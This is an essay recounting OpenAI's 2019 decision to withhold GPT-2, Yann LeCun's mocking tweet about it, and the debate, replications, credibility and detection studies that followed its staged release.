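# Yann LeCun's mockery of OpenAI for withholding GPT-2

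## What OpenAI withheld in February 2019, and why

GPT-2 is a program that writes text. OpenAI, a San Francisco research lab that was then a nonprofit, announced it on 14 February 2019 but declined to publish the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. Five days later Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, mocked the decision on Twitter, asking whether we should stop making babies, since every new human can spread fake news too. The following month LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks, the kind of program GPT-2 is.

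### Language models and their weights

A language model is a program trained to predict the next word of a text. Given the opening of a sentence, it assigns a probability to each word that might follow. Adding one of the likely words to the text and running the program again, a few hundred times over, produces a new piece of writing. During training, the model predicts the next word in an enormous number of passages, and after each batch an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the right word becomes a little more probable. Researchers call those numbers parameters, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size. Shevlane points out in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis built on interviews with AI researchers, that nobody has to prepare the answers by hand, since the text already contains them. A lab can therefore train on as much of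 the web as it can collect and process.

A model's weights, the file of its learned parameters, are the expensive part to produce. Shevlane cites an estimate by researchers at the software company Salesforce that training GPT-2 cost about $250,000, whereas adapting BERT, a smaller language model from Google, to a new task cost about $3. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained model without paying to train it. They can run it on their own machines, retrain it for a purpose its maker never intended, and pass copies on. If the maker later regrets publishing, it can remove the file from its own website but can't recall the copies. Withholding the weights leaves a lab free to publish them later.

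### What GPT-2 was

OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), describes GPT-2 as a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To exclude low-quality pages, OpenAI used only those linked from the discussion site Reddit in posts that had earned at least three points from other users. GPT-2 had more than ten times as many parameters as GPT, OpenAI's model of the previous year, and was trained on more than ten times as much text, but the method was otherwise much the same.

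Scale alone improved performance considerably. OpenAI tested GPT-2 on tasks the model had not been specifically trained for, and it beat the previous record on several of them. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, it answered 70.7 per cent correctly, compared with a previous best of 63.7 per cent and a human score above 92 per cent. It was well behind specialised systems at translation and summarising.

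GPT-2's prose caught the attention of outsiders. *This Article Is Fake News. But It's Also The Work of AI* (Kahn, 2019) reprinted one of OpenAI's samples in full. A person had written the first two sentences, which reported that someone had stolen a train carriage of nuclear material in Cincinnati and that nobody knew where it was. GPT-2 wrote the rest, including the railway line, an email from the Department of Energy to Ohio news outlets, and a statement from the US Energy Secretary, Tom Hicks. The story reads like a news agency report, but it is wrong wherever one can check it. The Energy Secretary was Rick Perry, and the research park from which the material had supposedly vanished is in North Carolina.

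A second sample, about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, became the best known. GPT-2 invented a biologist at the University of La Paz to study them and contradicted itself by giving the unicorns four horns. Cockburn (2019) reports in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* that the program needed ten attempts to produce the text. OpenAI disclosed that it had picked the samples by hand. It also said that the model gave reasonable results about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit and Miley Cyrus, did worse on technical subjects, and sometimes repeated itself or described fires burning under water.

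GPT-2 is tiny by the standards of 2026. Its 2020 successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, and since 2025 anyone has been able to download models with around a trillion, more than six hundred times as many as GPT-2. In June 2024, *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) put the cost of training a GPT-2-class model from scratch at around $20.

### What OpenAI published and what it kept

On 14 February, OpenAI published a technical paper, a small version of the model, and the sampling code, which is the program that generates text from a trained model. The small version was less than a tenth of the size of the full model. OpenAI first said it had 117 million parameters, and later gave the figure as 124 million. The licence let people do almost anything with it. OpenAI asked them only to use GPT-2 responsibly and to label its output.

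OpenAI withheld the training code, the dataset and the weights of the full model. It also withheld two intermediate-sized versions described in the paper. To reproduce the full model, an outsider would have to collect the web pages, write the training code and pay for the computing.

The announcement named four malicious uses:

- writing misleading news articles;
- impersonating people online;
- automating abusive or faked posts on social media;
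- automating spam and phishing, the messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money.

OpenAI also listed good uses, among them writing assistants, better chatbots and speech recognition. It argued that programs like GPT-2, together with earlier ones that faked images, audio and video, were making fake content and disinformation campaigns cheaper. It summarized the danger as deceptive, biased or abusive language "at scale". The argument is about what happens when lies, which people can already write without help, cost almost nothing to produce.

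Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review for *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) that his colleagues had quickly found it easy to generate malicious-looking content when testing the model. He said that if the technology matured, which he thought would take "one or two years", people could use it for disinformation or propaganda.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months. It acknowledged that other researchers had the skill to reproduce GPT-2 and publish the result, but said that withholding the weights would limit how many could do so at first and give the field time to talk.

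Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai who had helped to develop the methods behind such models, estimated how much time withholding GPT-2 would gain in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), published the day after the announcement. The original GPT had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. GPT-2 had ten times the parameters, so it would need roughly eighty processors for a month, which would cost about $50,000 to rent, or perhaps $100,000 after false starts. He expected other organisations to need at least a couple of months to catch up. His figure is well below the Salesforce one, but a government that wanted to sway an election could have afforded either, and governments were the misusers Howard feared most. Withholding the model could therefore provide some months of warning and some protection against people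 with little money.

Shevlane's thesis draws on two years of interviews and includes an account of the lab's motives from a senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron. Cameron recalled that staff spent part of 2018 playing with the model and asking one another whether to worry about "deep fakes for text". Some urged the lab not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron was in an airport generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, was startled at how good the model had become, and posted the samples for colleagues.

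OpenAI had other reasons besides fear of misuse. Cameron also described the decision as "a symbolic thing", reasoning that progress was fast and that researchers would not be ready when the stakes were high unless they started changing their publication habits while the stakes were low and the exercise looked faintly silly. Such a rehearsal can be worthwhile even if the model turns out to be harmless, which makes the decision harder to judge by its results. Competition mattered too. In January 2019 researchers at Google had published a blog post about a related design and listed the generation of realistic, long articles among its exciting applications. OpenAI's staff concluded that others were about to raise the subject and that they had better frame it first. OpenAI's public case mentioned publication norms but led with malicious use, so it gave readers an incomplete idea of why the lab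 had acted.

### "Too dangerous to release"

The claim that GPT-2 was "too dangerous to release", which most people who remember the episode attribute to OpenAI, comes from headlines. The words appear neither in OpenAI's announcement nor in Clark's remarks to MIT Technology Review. Cockburn's article in *The Independent* of 15 February attributes the phrase to the program's "creators" in its headline and, slightly altered, in its first sentence, but none of its lengthy quotations from OpenAI support the attribution. Gizmodo's headline also attributed the words "Too Dangerous to Release" to the company, and The Hustle ran the headline *OpenAI says its new robo-writer is too dangerous for public release*. The AI researcher Mitchell later called this kind of headline overwrought.

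The phrase had some basis. OpenAI did write that it was withholding the model because of "concerns about malicious applications", and a headline editor could fairly think the phrase meant much the same. But it presented a worry as a finding, and it applied to GPT-2 a concern about a whole class of present and future programs. The Next Web reported OpenAI's own correction that the lab had not known GPT-2 to be dangerous, but had been unsure it was safe, and was concerned about text generators in general. The same article partly blamed OpenAI for the confusion, because it had sent journalists an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing such systems at all. Readers naturally took GPT-2 to be an example of the systems whose release was in question.

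### Why the decision jarred

Machine learning researchers normally put their code and trained models online along with the paper, partly so that other scientists could check that a model performed as described and build on it. Google had done this with BERT less than six months before OpenAI withheld GPT-2, and the digital-rights group EFF credited that release with a wave of further research. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), OpenAI was the first major research organisation known to have given safety as its reason for keeping AI work secret.

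OpenAI was an odd organisation to be the first to withhold a model. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others had founded it in 2015 because, according to The Hustle, they worried that the most powerful AI programs were all being developed in secret. In its founding announcement, OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, a commitment reflected in its name.

People who followed the lab closely had some warning that it might withhold research. In February 2018, several of its staff had joined academics in writing a long report on the malicious use of AI, in which they considered whether researchers should sometimes delay or forgo publishing a finding. In its charter, a statement of principles issued that spring, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its "traditional publishing". That August, in Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018),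 Clark conceded that selective openness would definitely set research back but said it was worth it. Few people outside a small policy circle had reason to see any of this as a sign of what the lab would do with its next language model.

The way OpenAI announced the news made matters worse. It had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, an agreement to publish nothing before a set hour. Embargoes are routine in science reporting, and this one explains why so many stories appeared on the same day. But OpenAI had also let some of the reporters try the model. MIT Technology Review and Axios both tested it. According to Gizmodo, *The Guardian* fed it the opening line of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and published a fake news article that the model had written in fifteen seconds. Most language-model researchers had only the paper, a page of hand-picked samples and the small version of the model.

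## What LeCun wrote, and how other researchers reacted

LeCun was one of several researchers who made fun of the decision. Vincent reported in The Verge that they had a running joke about making an amazing breakthrough in the lab that was unfortunately too dangerous to share. Others criticized the decision seriously, and a few defended OpenAI.

### The tweet of 19 February

The Next Web reproduces LeCun's tweet in full. He wrote that any new human being might produce fake news, spread conspiracy theories and influence people, and asked, "Should we stop making babies then?" He put both sentences between mock HTML tags reading "trolling-joking". The tweet doesn't mention OpenAI or GPT-2, but its date and subject leave little doubt about the target. People also attribute a Facebook post about GPT-2 to LeCun, but only the tweet is traceable.

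LeCun had used the same device in early 2016, when he posted on Facebook about the fear that AI might take over the world, between tags reading "not being really serious". Muehlhauser (2016) preserved the text in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. LeCun began with a view he had often stated in public, that an AI apocalypse was extremely unlikely, that any risk of one was decades off, and that it would take a string of stupid engineering mistakes, like building a car with a huge engine, no off switch and no brakes. He then jokingly proposed protecting humanity from an evil general-purpose AI by building a second, specialised AI that does nothing except destroy the first. Because the tags enclosed the whole post, Muehlhauser, who had once run an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, had to guess which parts LeCun meant seriously. He answered only the opening.

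The whole 2019 tweet is a joke. It is two sentences long and labelled as trolling, so it would be unfair to treat it as LeCun's considered view of how labs should publish. Still, the joke is only funny if the comparison has some force, and readers can examine that comparison without assuming he would have defended every step.

### The joke as an argument

Spelled out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

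1. People could use GPT-2 to spread falsehoods.
2. Any new person could also spread falsehoods.
3. We do not prevent births for that reason.
4. So the mere possibility of misuse does not justify withholding GPT-2.

LeCun's comparison to babies would have been a good reply if OpenAI had held that anything a liar could use should be withheld, since a lab following that rule would publish almost nothing. Delip Rao, an expert in text generation who had worked on detecting fake news, raised a similar objection when he told Vincent that GPT-2 could be misused, but so could any similar model released so far. Rao's comparison is harder for OpenAI to answer because the earlier models were also software.

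But OpenAI's stated fear was of deception "at scale", and babies and programs differ most in how fast their numbers can grow. Each new human propagandist takes nearly twenty years to raise. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, made the contrast on the day of the announcement in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. He said that a system is easy to copy once a lab has trained it, and that GPT-2 could write coherent text at "a superhuman rate and scale". In *OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Lowe (2019), then a doctoral student at McGill University, considered a hypothetical program that wrote as well as a person. He expected it to let people who could not afford thousands of writers run large disinformation campaigns, and to let governments that already ran them run bigger ones. He argued that the number of messages matters because people are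 swayed by how many others around them seem to hold a view, even a senseless one.

The third step is also weak because the two remedies differ so much in severity. Even if we knew many children would grow up to be liars, we would not stop having them, because that would be monstrous. When a file is held back for some months, researchers lose time and opportunities, which is a real but much smaller harm. The comparison therefore leaves open whether a moderate risk could justify a moderate precaution.

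Rao's comments to Vincent suggest a better reply to OpenAI than LeCun's tweet. Rao said that the quality of the writing rarely limits fake news, since much of it consists of pieces copied and pasted from other stories. If the hard part of propaganda is getting people to read it, a machine that writes more of it may change very little.

Suppose a propagandist employs ten writers who together produce 100 articles a day, but the propagandist's websites and accounts can find readers for only 60. If GPT-2 then produces 10,000 usable articles a day for the propagandist, people still read only 60, because the model increases the number of articles written but not the number that can find readers. Policy researchers now use the term marginal risk for the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do. Measured in articles read, the marginal risk in this example is zero.

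The answer is different for a second propagandist who has the same websites and accounts but only one writer. People read 10 of this propagandist's articles a day without the model and 60 with it. The first propagandist might also dismiss the ten writers and spend their wages on more accounts, which would raise the limit of 60. So the argument from reach is strongest for large operations that already have more text than they can distribute, and weakest for small ones that have an audience but few writers.

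News articles are also the kind of propaganda that best suits Rao's argument. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, was more worried about fake comments. His essay *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), published in the online AI magazine The Gradient, described astroturfing, or faking popular support. A comment beneath a popular article can reach the readers the article already has. When somebody flooded the US Federal Communications Commission with fake messages against net neutrality, the near-identical wording exposed the fakes. Paying people to write varied messages is slow and expensive. Zelikman argued that GPT-2 could produce short, varied and realistic comments in any quantity.

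Even then, somebody has to get the comments posted. Rao pointed out that most spam filters check signals such as a user's internet address and recent activity as well as the writing. Zelikman agreed that such checks should help, at least temporarily. In the scenario he described, the number of accounts that could pass for real people would then limit how many comments got posted. Neither he nor Rao gave measurements of how tight such limits were, so in February 2019 the size of the marginal risk was mostly a matter of judgement.

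### Who would bear the cost

Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech and director of machine learning (ML) research at Nvidia, attacked the decision in earnest. Vincent quotes her tweet calling it "Malicious BS" and her blog post accusing OpenAI of using its clout to "make ML research more closed and inaccessible".

Her main argument was that withholding GPT-2 would burden the wrong people. Most academics could not afford the computing to rebuild it, but a determined and well-funded group could, including a state that ran online propaganda. Howard's cost estimate supports her argument. Sam Bowman of New York University made much the same complaint to Axios, calling the decision a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed research without making anyone safer in the long run.

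This argument is strong if governments are the main danger, but weaker if spammers or small-time fraudsters are, since the price would have deterred them as much as it did most academics.

Anandkumar also told Axios that "we're still very far away from the risks" and that it was too early to withhold any research. She told Vincent that automated spam and misinformation were a real threat, but that limiting access to this model would not solve it. The two remarks are compatible if she meant that GPT-2 was not yet good enough to carry out the threat. They are still separate objections, because how easily a hostile government could rebuild GPT-2 mattered only if the model was dangerous.

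Jeremy Howard thought withholding GPT-2 would also harm the public. The only practical defence he could see against machine-written disinformation was to use the same tools to identify it and push back, and he expected many people working on that to achieve more than a few. People without the model would also have a poorer idea of what it could and could not do. But he also drew an analogy with computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program are expected to help others prepare before publishing the details. Attacks that nobody has had time to prepare for, called zero-days, can do enormous damage, and he did not want AI researchers to treat them as acceptable. He thought releasing GPT-2 would bring malicious use sooner but withholding it would leave fewer defences, and he wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should publish.

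### The complaint about publicity

Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objected mainly to the fuss over GPT-2. In a blog post that Zeus News reprinted, he agreed that programs able to fabricate realistic text posed some risk to society. He had thought so since 2015, when he trained a network to write product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But he was puzzled that OpenAI behaved as though its technology differed from everyone else's. He considered GPT-2 good but ordinary work that tens of strong labs might have produced within a month or two, so he could not see what withholding it achieved.

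Lipton thought OpenAI had probably orchestrated the press coverage, and that it had a history of doing so. He complained that it had once got a story in the *New York Times* for the unsurprising finding that a program trained on the wrong objective learns behaviour its makers dislike. According to VentureBeat, François Chollet, who created the widely used programming library Keras, called the handling of GPT-2 an irresponsible, fear-mongering publicity stunt.

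One of Lipton's readers objected that OpenAI had already answered him by saying it wanted to gain time for discussion. Lipton replied that trying to address a question is different from answering it convincingly, and that a publicity stunt was a poor way to start a serious conversation.

LeCun's criticism was better justified for GPT-2's method than for its results. Zelikman's essay in The Gradient gives figures for LAMBADA, a test in which a program must predict a word from a long passage. The test measures perplexity, which falls as a model assigns more probability to the right word. The best previous score was 99, GPT-2 scored 8.6, and people score between 1 and 2. The method was familiar, but the improvement was unusually large, and someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to care whether its method is new. GPT-2's unicorn story shocked Lowe, who had spent part of late 2016 searching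 his own dialogue program's output for a single plausible sentence. Howard argued that showing that something is possible is often the most important step in developing a technology, and that researchers who saw nothing new in GPT-2 had missed why everyone else was amazed.

Lipton was right that OpenAI had sought the coverage. Jack Clark explained why in the 80,000 Hours interview, before most of the criticism had appeared. He compared GPT-2 to a lawnmower that sometimes drips oil on the grass, and said most manufacturers would not open their publicity with the leak. He said OpenAI had opened with GPT-2's problems because journalists felt that such problems got too little attention, and it hoped that a better discussion would follow. His colleague Amanda Askell added that the lab was at least being honest, because people who disagreed could see what it was doing and why.

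OpenAI could still have wanted publicity. Lowe, who had interned there in 2017, found it easy to believe that the staff were sincere. But he admitted that outsiders had only the staff's word for it, and that a nonprofit funded partly by donations benefited from being in the news.

Brundage later conceded part of the complaint, telling Vincent that OpenAI "should have been more precise" in distinguishing GPT-2 from text generators in general. The lab had warned journalists that the model sometimes broke down, but they noticed this for themselves less than the lab had expected. EFF thought OpenAI could at least have brought the journalists together with outside experts, and compared the resulting stories with earlier hype about Facebook's AI research. A false story had claimed that Facebook, LeCun's employer, shut down an AI for inventing its own language.

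### Whether exposure protects people

Hugh Zhang of Stanford asked for full release in The Gradient's *OpenAI* (2019), the essay to which Zelikman was replying, because he thought wide knowledge of a deceptive technology was the best protection against it. He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as atom bombs and engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. Society has to restrict nuclear weapons because knowing about them does not save anyone from fallout, but a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know that it exists. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people then knew that photographs could be altered, whereas a picture of Vladimir Putin riding a bear fools hardly anyone now that everybody has heard of Photoshop.

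Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to be dangerous. He thought the unicorn prompt made its writing look better than it was, since a nonsensical sentence can go unnoticed in a nonsensical story, and he judged that none of OpenAI's samples was suitable for direct misuse. He later corrected the essay after Alec Radford, the lead researcher on GPT-2, told him that he had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples. Zhang acknowledged that the right ones were much closer in quality to the samples OpenAI had showcased.

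A gap in the Photoshop argument is that people can learn that programs write convincing prose even if nobody publishes the weights. Many had already learned it from a week of alarming headlines. Zhang answered that few people read a lab's research blog, while what outsiders build with open models reaches many more. His example was a website that shows photographs of people who do not exist.

Zelikman replied that text is harder to do without than photographs. A picture online usually supports a claim that somebody has made in words, so readers can distrust pictures and still follow the conversation, which they couldn't do if they distrusted all writing by strangers. He went through the ways people might adapt and found a drawback in each. Sites could verify every user's identity, but then nobody could post anonymously. People could read only those they already trusted, but that would formalise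 echo chambers and make open forums impossible. They could write longer comments, but few people want to, and a later model could imitate those too.

The two were closer in practice than their titles suggest. Zhang's essay in The Gradient allows for a small delay before release if OpenAI commits to a date. Zelikman expected someone to put a copy online within a few months whatever OpenAI did. He would have supported a fixed delay if he had believed lawmakers and researchers would use the time, but he thought an open-ended refusal put more pressure on them. He also wanted OpenAI to share the model with some nonprofit institutions under contract, for specific research.

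### The panel, and who had to prove what

Some critics put their case to OpenAI's staff directly. TWIML's *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019), a podcast episode of 25 February, records a live-streamed panel with OpenAI's Askell and Brundage, Anandkumar, Robert Munro of the translation company Lilt, and the independent researcher Stephen Merity. According to VentureBeat, Askell and Brundage said that OpenAI was being cautious because it was not highly confident that people would do more good than harm with the model, and that it was considering a programme to give vetted researchers or companies access. Anandkumar called the approach counterproductive. She said it would hurt students and academics in marginalised communities most and do little to stop malicious groups, who could work from the paper and blog post OpenAI had already published.

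Askell and Brundage wanted some confidence that GPT-2 would do more good than harm before they released it. Rao wanted evidence of harm before anyone withheld it, and told Vincent that OpenAI had not spent enough time "proving it was actually dangerous". With so little evidence either way, the decision depended largely on which side had to prove its case. In LeCun's joke, release is the default, since nobody asks parents to show that a child will never spread a conspiracy theory. OpenAI departed from that default because release is irreversible. Clark pointed to face-swapping programs for video. Their makers had published the code, and people soon used it to make pornography of others without their consent.

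Putting the burden of proof on those who favor release is a problem because outsiders cannot easily test a model they do not have. Clark himself raised this in a tweet that The Next Web reproduces, asking how to assess the risk of something whose abilities only show up in testing, and who should do it. Brundage told Vincent that OpenAI was "acutely aware" of the trade-off and might invite more people to try the model.

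Lowe would not say whether GPT-2 had warranted so much caution. He wanted researchers to settle general rules for such cases somewhere other than Twitter, perhaps at a workshop alongside a major conference, and suggested a safety checklist for researchers to use before publishing. He had seen people argue that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had behaved more responsibly when it announced WaveNet, a program that imitates human speech, without such fuss. Lowe noted that the original WaveNet announcement had not mentioned ethics.

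The sarcasm of prominent researchers disappointed Lowe. As a master's student he had been easily influenced by famous people in the field, and he thought a newcomer who saw one of them joke about nerds refusing to release their silly model would adopt the attitude without examining the argument. His description fits LeCun's tweet, but he named nobody.

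## From partial to full release, and what the delay showed

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 on 5 November 2019, nearly nine months after announcing it (Synced, 2019). By then OpenAI had released two intermediate versions, and two master's students had put a full-sized copy online. OpenAI and its partners had also studied how convincing the model's writing was and how reliably a program could detect it.

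### Four releases

In February, OpenAI published only the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. It set no schedule for releasing the larger versions but promised to discuss the decision again in six months. In May, it updated the announcement and added a plan to release them one at a time, so that people could examine each version and see its effects before the next came out.

The May version had 355 million parameters, though OpenAI first gave the figure as 345 million. OpenAI thought it was riskier than the smallest model but much less risky than the full one. It also believed many groups could already train a model as good. OpenAI shared the two larger versions privately with partners, and published a large collection of text from all four sizes for research on detection.

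In August OpenAI released the version with 774 million parameters, though some of the evidence it cited seemed to count against doing so. In one group of readers, 72 per cent judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*, and OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious. It also thought that detection programs were not yet accurate enough. More encouragingly, other labs were cooperating. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a model of the full size. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's technical report on the process, gives as a further reason that people were already putting the smaller versions to good use, for instance in tools that complete code or correct grammar.

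By November OpenAI had much less reason to withhold the full model, because other developers had released larger ones. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan to give the field a complete example of a staged release. It hoped that publishing the 1.5-billion-parameter model would help researchers detect machine-generated text. It also noted that readers found the full model's writing only slightly more credible than the August version's, and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code for doing so and no actual cases.

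### The copies

In June 2019, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter model and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), he estimated that the project had taken him about 200 hours and €600 to €800. The cost was so low because Google let him use its computers for free, including about a week on a machine more powerful than the one he believed OpenAI had used.

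After Leahy asked for objections, Jack Clark and two of the researchers behind GPT-2 talked with him for an hour, but he still meant to publish. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, then persuaded him that researchers needed to accept some safety norms before somebody built a model that really was dangerous. On 13 June, in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, Leahy announced that he would not release his model. He wanted researchers to be able to delay a release without fearing ridicule, even if their worries turned out to be wrong. LeCun's joke had been that kind of ridicule. Shevlane's source inside OpenAI described a position similar to Leahy's, that of practising caution while the stakes were low.

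The stakes in Leahy's case were very low, because his model was poor. In *Addendum* (Leahy, 2019), he reported that its perplexity on LAMBADA was 109, worse than both GPT-2's 8.6 and the record GPT-2 had broken. He doubted that it wrote as well as the smallest GPT-2, but thought that someone might still save computing by starting from it and that he could easily fix what had gone wrong. Still, his failure is some evidence that withholding the training code mattered, because he had the published paper and ample hardware, and differences in his training setup were enough to ruin the result.

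Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University did better, and published their weights in August. *OpenGPT-2* describes them as master's students with no previous experience of language modelling. They adapted the code of GROVER, a similar model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to write and detect fake news, and collected their own web pages from Reddit links. They reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests and put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, the figure Howard had estimated the day after OpenAI's announcement. They thought that withholding GPT-2 protected nobody because so many people could replicate it, and that the best tool for detecting machine-written text was a model that could write it.

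Anandkumar had predicted that well-funded groups would be able to copy GPT-2 and most academics would not. The Brown students are a partial exception, since Google provided their computing too. Without such a sponsor, the $50,000 cost would have stopped most students and most spammers. For the first six months, no comparable model was public, largely because the other groups able to release one chose not to. From August onwards, anybody could download a model about as good as the one OpenAI was withholding, so the last two months of the delay can't have protected much.

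### What researchers measured in the meantime

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain ran the credibility studies. In the first, they gave GPT-2 the opening of a *New York Times* article and picked the most readable continuations. About 66 per cent of readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible, compared with about 75 per cent for the two larger models.

A person had chosen those stories, which a propagandist producing thousands of articles could not afford to do. The second study therefore used 300 stories from each model, with only an automatic filter to remove debris such as advertisements. Two hundred people per model each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score out of 10:

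| Model | Mean credibility score |
|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 |
| 774 million parameters | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.91 |

The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Some suspected fake news, but none said that a machine had written it.

These scores are limited evidence of danger. Every story grew from the first sentence of one article, about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and readers can find a story credible without changing their minds because of it. OpenAI's use of the scores also shows a weakness of staged release. In November it argued, correctly, that the full model added little to the 774-million-parameter version, but the larger jump in credibility had come with that smaller version, published in August. A lab that compares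 each model only with its last release can move through a series of acceptable steps to a model it would have refused to publish at the start.

Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They further trained a copy of the model on each of four sets of texts: the manifestos of white supremacist attackers, speeches by the leader of Islamic State, Marxist-Leninist works and anarchist writings. They had each copy complete the sentence "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and compared the vocabulary and topics of about fifty outputs from each. The outputs differed clearly by ideology, with some lapses. For example, the white supremacist model briefly produced calls for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because one manifesto set out arguments against Christianity in order to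 rebut them. The researchers showed that GPT-2 could imitate extremist prose with few resources, but they did not test whether the prose would recruit anyone.

The extra training also made the text harder to detect. GROVER's detector flagged far fewer of the extremist outputs than of ordinary GPT-2 text, although it almost never labelled human writing as machine-written. Solaiman and colleagues report that in OpenAI's tests, a simple detector classified 88 per cent of passages correctly when the smallest GPT-2 had generated the fakes, but only 74 per cent when the largest had. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent. OpenAI built a better detector from RoBERTa, a language model that researchers at Facebook, LeCun's employer, had published openly. It reached about 95 per cent on the largest GPT-2.

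A detector that is 95 per cent accurate can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day, 10,000 of them written by a program. A detector that errs on 5 per cent of each kind will catch 9,500 of the program's posts but also flag 49,500 posts by people, so more than four in five of the flagged posts will be human-written. At 99.9 per cent accuracy it would wrongly flag only 990, which is why OpenAI thought a working system would need roughly that accuracy. Short texts were harder to detect, with accuracy passing 90 per cent only at around seventy words, longer than many of the fake comments that Zelikman feared.

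Solaiman and colleagues concluded that websites would have to keep relying on other signals, such as how many accounts share an internet address. This partly reassured them, because it meant that better machine writing alone would not be enough for large-scale abuse. Rao had said much the same in February.

### What the quiet months can prove

OpenAI had looked for misuse mainly by watching public forums where people had previously organised disinformation or harassment. Its staff found a handful of explicit plans from people who seemed to lack the skill to carry them out. They believed press coverage had prompted the discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May. This lends some support to Lipton's complaint about publicity. The staff could say much less about governments and sophisticated criminals, who do not plan in public, though they knew that several governments had experimented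 with GPT-2 and other language models.

The lack of visible misuse is decent evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about states. Even among amateurs, it could mean either that GPT-2 was never much use to them or that the full version would have been useful but they could not get it.

The period after November 2019 helps to decide between these, because anyone could then download the full model. If the delay had been preventing a large increase in machine-written spam and fake news, that increase should have followed soon after. Five years after the decision, Clark (2024) wrote in *Import AI 375* that all the misuses on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came far later, and that so far they had mattered less than he expected. By then he had left OpenAI and helped to found a rival lab, Anthropic. His account is strong evidence against the idea that GPT-2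 itself was dangerous, but it is less conclusive about covert propaganda, which is meant to pass for ordinary opinion and so may go unnoticed.

Clark thought he and his colleagues had gone wrong by asking what an evil OpenAI would do with the model. Few organisations had OpenAI's skills, and misuse became common only once programs like ChatGPT made the technology simple to use. He considered the mass production of low-grade web pages to make money the most disruptive use so far, and they had not listed it. He also regretted that they had tested so few of their fears. They had studied fake news but had run no experiment on impersonation.

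Clark also suspected that withholding GPT-2 had encouraged people to copy it, by giving them something to prove. OpenGPT-2, subtitled "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", fits this well. GROVER, which he also mentions, is a weaker example because its makers at first withheld their own largest versions. Finally, he roughly estimated that a model that cost $50,000 to $100,000 to train in 2019 cost $250 to $500 in 2024, and concluded that nobody can control a technology that becomes so cheap so quickly. That is a good argument against expecting to keep a model secret for years, but OpenAI had asked for months, and the fall in cost is little evidence of whether that delay was worthwhile.

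Their value depends partly on what OpenAI wanted from them. In 2019 Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if none existed, somebody had to create them. Even a harmless model could provide such an example. In the same article, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the attempt at a gradual release but doubted that it warranted "all the fanfare".

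### Propaganda with stronger models

Propagandists now routinely use language models far more capable than GPT-2. This use can show whether OpenAI was right about the general danger, but not that GPT-2 itself needed to be withheld in 2019.

Wack and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest measurements in *Generative propaganda*. They studied DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that had begun using AI to produce its articles. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, they examined nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the change and found that output had doubled. The site also covered a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. OpenAI had predicted roughly this outcome in 2019. However, a before-and-after comparison of one site cannot rule out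 that it also had more money or staff, and persuading survey respondents who are given an article is easier than getting the public to open it.

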